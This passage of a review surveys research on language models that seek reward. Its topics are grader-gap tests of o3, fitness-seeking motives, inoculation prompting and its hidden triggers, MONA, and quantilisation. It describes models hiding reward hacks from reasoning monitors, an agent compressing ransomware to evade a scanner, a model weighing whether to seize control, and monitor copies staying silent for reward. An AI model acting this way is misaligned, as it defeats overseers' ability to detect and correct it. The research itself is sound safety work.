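### What the grader gap leaves open

The measure doesn't distinguish between a model that wants a high score as a terminal goal and one that wants it only so that its developers don't retrain it. Both would switch to single quotation marks after learning that the grader prefers them, so both would show a large gap. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both motives. Their results count against the idea that o3 had only learned habits unconnected with graders, but they don't show that it has reward as a terminal goal.

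The two would lead to different behaviour only once grading stopped mattering. Even then, it is unclear what a model with approval as its terminal goal would do if nobody was there to give it.

The measure also covers only the parties the researchers included. Something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. Differences between the documents could also make one party more convincing than another. That would affect the size of any single gap, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that grows between checkpoints given the same documents.

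Most of the reported rates come from a single finetuned copy. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one case five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 per cent. But the true variation could be larger, because the five sets of documents shared more than 80 per cent of their text and the runs used an earlier training recipe. The finetuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare them before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

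The main evidence about ordinary training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own recipe right, had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't worked well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every training run has the effect seen in o3.

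The method may also stop working as models improve, because a model that realised someone had planted its beliefs could hide how it would otherwise have acted on them. Most tasks so far have been short and simple. In more complicated settings, models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs, even when they could state them correctly when asked directly.

### Fitness-seeking

Some motives would make a model perform well in training without making it want reward as such. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for the whole family of misaligned motives that centre on doing well in training and tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three idealised members of this family:

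- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the total that reinforces its current action, which is the reward for that action plus later rewards, usually discounted.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to go on influencing what the AI does once it is in use, and will give up reward for this if necessary.

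If a model receives one reward at the end of each episode, the first two behave identically. They can behave differently when different actions earn different rewards, as under MONA. Redwood Research suggests that a return-on-the-action seeker might be safer, because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible.

Fitness-seeking excludes fixed habits such as copying expected test answers into the code, which Redwood Research calls reward hacking. It also excludes scheming, in which an AI wants influence after training only as a means to some further goal. Redwood Research thinks training may be more likely to produce fitness-seeking than scheming. A schemer has to remember that it is pursuing high scores only for the sake of something else, and this extra reasoning may fade if training never requires it.

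The grader gap wouldn't distinguish these motives, because a schemer or an influence seeker would also follow the grader's preferences whenever the grader helped decide whether it survived. Redwood Research describes a test that might distinguish them, in which developers give an AI real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated computer system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if its developers then refuse to deploy it. An influence seeker should leave the reward unchanged because it wants to be deployed.

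It is difficult to get the AI to believe the offer, because it might suspect that its developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they did train against the behaviour, a reward-seeker might only learn to distrust such offers. Training could also replace the reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect, so passing the test after such training provides little reassurance.

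Redwood Research doesn't consider fitness-seekers inevitable. Methods such as inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions a model receives in training, may let models with good motives score nearly as well as fitness-seekers.

### Varied training and general strategies

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models learn more about their own situation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a more precise way to study such trends. Its mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work in many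 environments.

Training on more kinds of task could favour reward-seeking over task-specific tricks. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each earn reward in all 10,000 episodes. If the same episodes are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while the general habit can still earn reward in all 10,000. The habit could therefore become dominant even if it started out much rarer than the tricks.

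The general habit of thinking about the grader has an advantage only if reinforcing it in one of the 100 kinds of task also strengthens it in the others. The habit also has to work well enough to compete, and a model that guesses badly at what its grader rewards may earn less than one that has learned a good trick.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can likewise start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its starting probability and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in starting probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety of training by a roughly fixed factor.

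Developers would use varied training to stop an agent from running right instead of looking for the coin, but if the prediction is right, that training could also encourage the agent to think about its grader. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run, not runs with more and less varied tasks.

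## Training methods meant to keep reward from becoming the goal

Developers can make a language model less likely to end up with reward as its goal by changing the instructions they give it during training and how they reward it. They cannot directly replace a trained model's goal with a better formula.

### Asking for the shortcut

Suppose a grader checks each program with a single test, and a coding model earns full reward by writing code that always returns the answer the test expects. If the user asked for a working program, rewarding this shortcut teaches the model to put its score above the request. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the same grader but change the training prompt to ask for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs, so a model that takes the shortcut is following its instructions. After training, developers give the model ordinary prompts and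 hope it will follow those too.

Under the ordinary prompt, a model that wants reward takes the shortcut and outscores a model that does what the user asked. With the inoculation prompt, the user asks for the shortcut, so both models take it and earn the same reward, and training no longer favours the one that wants reward. Redwood Research recommends the method for this reason. By the same logic, the method doesn't correct a model that already wants reward, because that model earns as much as the other.

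Two groups developed the idea separately and then settled on the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models, meaning they trained them further to reproduce example answers. In one experiment, every example was code that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. The researchers counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

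All four inoculation prompts worked better than training on ordinary prompts and asking for a general solution afterwards. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, although it was trained only on shortcuts. Those examples probably still taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

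The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. In another experiment, users in the training examples always had the right answer to a maths problem, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour in the model before it is trained. In four cases, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it inoculated, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This method of choosing prompts failed in a fifth case, where the untrained model ignored the instructions altogether.

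The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), begins with a simpler example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals removed the capitals but left the Spanish.

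Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the training answer less surprising. If a model gives an answer probability $p$, the standard training loss is $-\ln p$. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.001 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 after the instruction, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7, and the model is under much less pressure to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

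They also tried the method against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, one of which consisted of reward hacking. But the models kept the narrow habits they had learned, even without the prompt. So an instruction about malice can stop a model from becoming broadly malicious even though it still takes shortcuts. Preventing the shortcuts as well requires a prompt that describes them, so developers have to know about them in advance.

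### When the old behaviour comes back

Both groups tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and can discover shortcuts its developers didn't foresee. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning, as MacDiarmid and colleagues described in 2025. Dubiński's group also found that inoculation prompting can hide misalignment instead of removing it.

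Their inoculated models behaved well on the usual test questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the one used in training. Harmless instructions of a similar form could also trigger the misbehaviour, even instructions with the opposite meaning. This happened with models trained on insecure code, on obvious lies and on answers in the persona of Hitler. Training a model on its own outputs, or including written reasoning in the examples, generally reduced the problem without eliminating it. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the effect there may be smaller than in most of these experiments.

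Two other common remedies left similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code used for training, then asked the models general questions. With 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 25 per cent when they told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in the coding examples. Even with only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate under the formatting instruction was 22.3 per cent. Models given further training on up to 10,000 good conversations passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the code.

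In the case of reward, the cue could be as common as a mention of tests. A coding model inoculated with "make only this test pass" might be trustworthy in conversation but not when its user asks it to pass a test. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, since they lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But developers can't rely on a clean result from a standard evaluation, because it may not include the cue.

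Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of reinforcement learning without inoculation prompts, on the tasks where developers trust the grading most, so that the model gets some direct practice at behaving well under ordinary prompts. It also warns that inoculation could encourage scheming. Inoculation is meant to let a model take shortcuts in training without losing its existing motives, and a model with a hidden goal could use the same idea to protect that goal.

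### Penalising what the model writes

A more obvious approach is to penalise a model whenever it writes about gaming its grader. Google did this by accident when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model writes before answering (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

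If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126, the number of silent hacks would have grown from about 11 to 46. Anyone judging the training by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop writing about it. The affected run was small and didn't produce any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. The mechanism probably will, because a model can avoid this kind of penalty by leaving out the incriminating words, which is often easier than solving the task properly.

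The same problem arises when developers train against any monitor that a model can learn to evade. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money and starts emailing ransomware, which a scanner detects in the outgoing code. If the developers then penalise the agent in training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer detects it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

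Google cites the accident as one reason it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research is more open to rewarding models for how they appear to think, because evidence about their thinking may reveal problems that other graders miss. It accepts, however, that training on this evidence can make the evidence uninformative. Google's result is a good reason to keep written reasoning for checking a model and to train on something else.

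### Shorter planning horizons

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent will take control of its reward. They discuss short-sightedness, imitation and quantilisation as possible ways to avoid this, but have concerns about all three. These methods restrict the maximising itself instead of trying to find a reward that is safe to maximise without limit.

MONA, described earlier, rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so an agent gains no reward from setting up a way to tamper with later rewards.

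Besides the camera and loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that wrote the tests for its own code. The model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, and a grader checked that they were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then bad programs that passed them. The MONA model received the same rewards at each step but had no incentive to write tests that would make the second step easier. It scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

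MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the same experiment, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step cheating is often easier to detect, and that designers should make each step no larger than they can reliably evaluate. Even a short step by a very capable agent might be too difficult to check.

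Another objection, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Richard Ngo, is that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. A language model may have picked up long-term aims elsewhere, for instance from the character its developers tried to give it, and may plan ahead to pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection. MONA removes an incentive for long-range cheating, but the model may still have other reasons to cheat.

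The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. It is strongest if overseers approve an action only when they could imagine finishing the task themselves from there. This would rule out many good plans that people could recognise but not carry out, so Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer overseers to estimate how useful the action will be to the agent. Overseers could get better estimates from a prediction market, but this can bring the cheating back. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden hint about nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the approval for giving the hint.

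Farquhar and colleagues don't generally recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still catch and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA's benefits don't yet justify the lost performance. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to find them all.

### Imitation and quantilisation

An imitator, like the agent that left the movable blocks alone, learns to do what a demonstrator would do, so it needs no reward. The main drawback is that imitation does little to train a model to do better than its demonstrator. An imitator also copies the demonstrator's faults, so a model that imitates people who work to please their examiners may learn to please examiners too.

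Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, allows a limited amount of improvement. The agent considers the actions a trusted policy might take, ranks them by estimated reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by how likely the trusted policy was to choose them. This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy:

$$P_{\text{quantiliser}}(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\,P_{\text{trusted}}(a).$$

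Suppose a trusted cleaner covers the camera once in a million decisions. If the agent picks from the top 1 per cent, it covers the camera at most once in 10,000 decisions. An agent that took the action with the highest estimated reward would cover the camera every time if that scored best.

The bound applies to a single decision, so the total risk grows with the number of decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance that the agent covers the camera at least once could reach 63 per cent. Picking from the top 10 per cent lowers this to about 10 per cent, but the agent then improves less on the trusted cleaner. If the trusted policy can supply complete plans, a designer could instead apply the method once to a whole plan. Either way, the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If the cleaner often covers the camera, a quantiliser may do so even more often.

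### An AI that only predicts

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a more radical change, a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would have no use for a reward because it would have no goal to pursue in the world.

It is difficult to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. If a company asks it which of 1,000 plans will most increase profits and a program automatically carries out the answer, the combined system plans and acts. A predictor could also become an agent itself if training taught it to choose answers for their effects. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts, like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, might try to make its forecasts come true. Bengio's design therefore depends on training the system to give the most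 probable answer without regard to the answer's effects.

Bengio suggests using the predictor as a guard for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. This would make the predictor useful without letting it act on its own, but the agent might search for harmful actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

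### Living with models that want a high score

Redwood Research also plans for the possibility that prevention fails. Its first worry is that a fitness-seeking model, which cares mainly about doing well in training and tests, will try only as hard as its graders can check. Safety research is hard to check, so such a model might produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. AI capabilities are easier to measure, and might advance faster than safety research.

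One remedy is to improve the grading late in training, particularly for safety research. A model that already wants a high score mainly has to learn what earns one, so a little good grading could change its behaviour quickly, though it wouldn't improve its motives. Developers might even change its behaviour by describing the new grading in the prompt. The model would have to believe them, so Redwood Research advises developers to be honest about rewards in at least one clearly marked part of the prompt. A model that keeps learning while in use would probably discover any lies.

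Another proposal is to give high scores to a model that seeks them, as long as it appears to cooperate. Developers can do this with almost no resources. The model would then have less reason to undermine them and, if it also had good motives, might focus on being useful.

Satisfying models works only while cooperation is their best option. Suppose a model expects to get 95 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, everything if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. It should cooperate as long as its chance of seizing control is below 95 per cent. A much more capable model might have better odds than that, and Redwood Research accepts that satisfying models isn't a permanent solution. Cohen's agent would be especially hard to satisfy, because it would act to reduce even a one-in-a-million risk to its reward.

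Developers could also try to choose which kind of fitness-seeking they get. Redwood Research calls the chosen motivation a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would train the model on documents that describe a fairly harmless desire for a high score. If flawed grading later rewarded shortcuts, training would be more likely to strengthen this desire than a more dangerous one. Ideally, the desire would stay the same when the model thought about it, outsiders could not exploit it by making the model offers, and developers could switch it off by satisfying it.

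Developers would risk teaching a model to want reward, which is what they hoped to avoid. Redwood Research warns that the model might explore more shortcuts, or become better at pursuing high scores in unexpected ways. Its skills might also come to depend on this desire, so that it would work less well once the desire was satisfied.

A reward-seeking model's selfishness could also help its developers. If one copy monitors another, it has no direct reason to hide the other's misbehaviour, because it cares only about its own reward. This fails if the monitor expects the other copy to take control and reward it for keeping quiet, or if it wants to stay in use and fears that its developers will withdraw every copy after a scandal. Redwood Research therefore treats monitoring as a backup.

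Several of these methods become weaker if companies also train models on everyday tasks, which they may do to fix sloppy work. Inoculation prompting relies on a model behaving well under ordinary prompts, where training hasn't rewarded it for exploiting grading mistakes. Once training includes everyday tasks, any mistake in grading them can teach the model to exploit such mistakes under ordinary prompts too.
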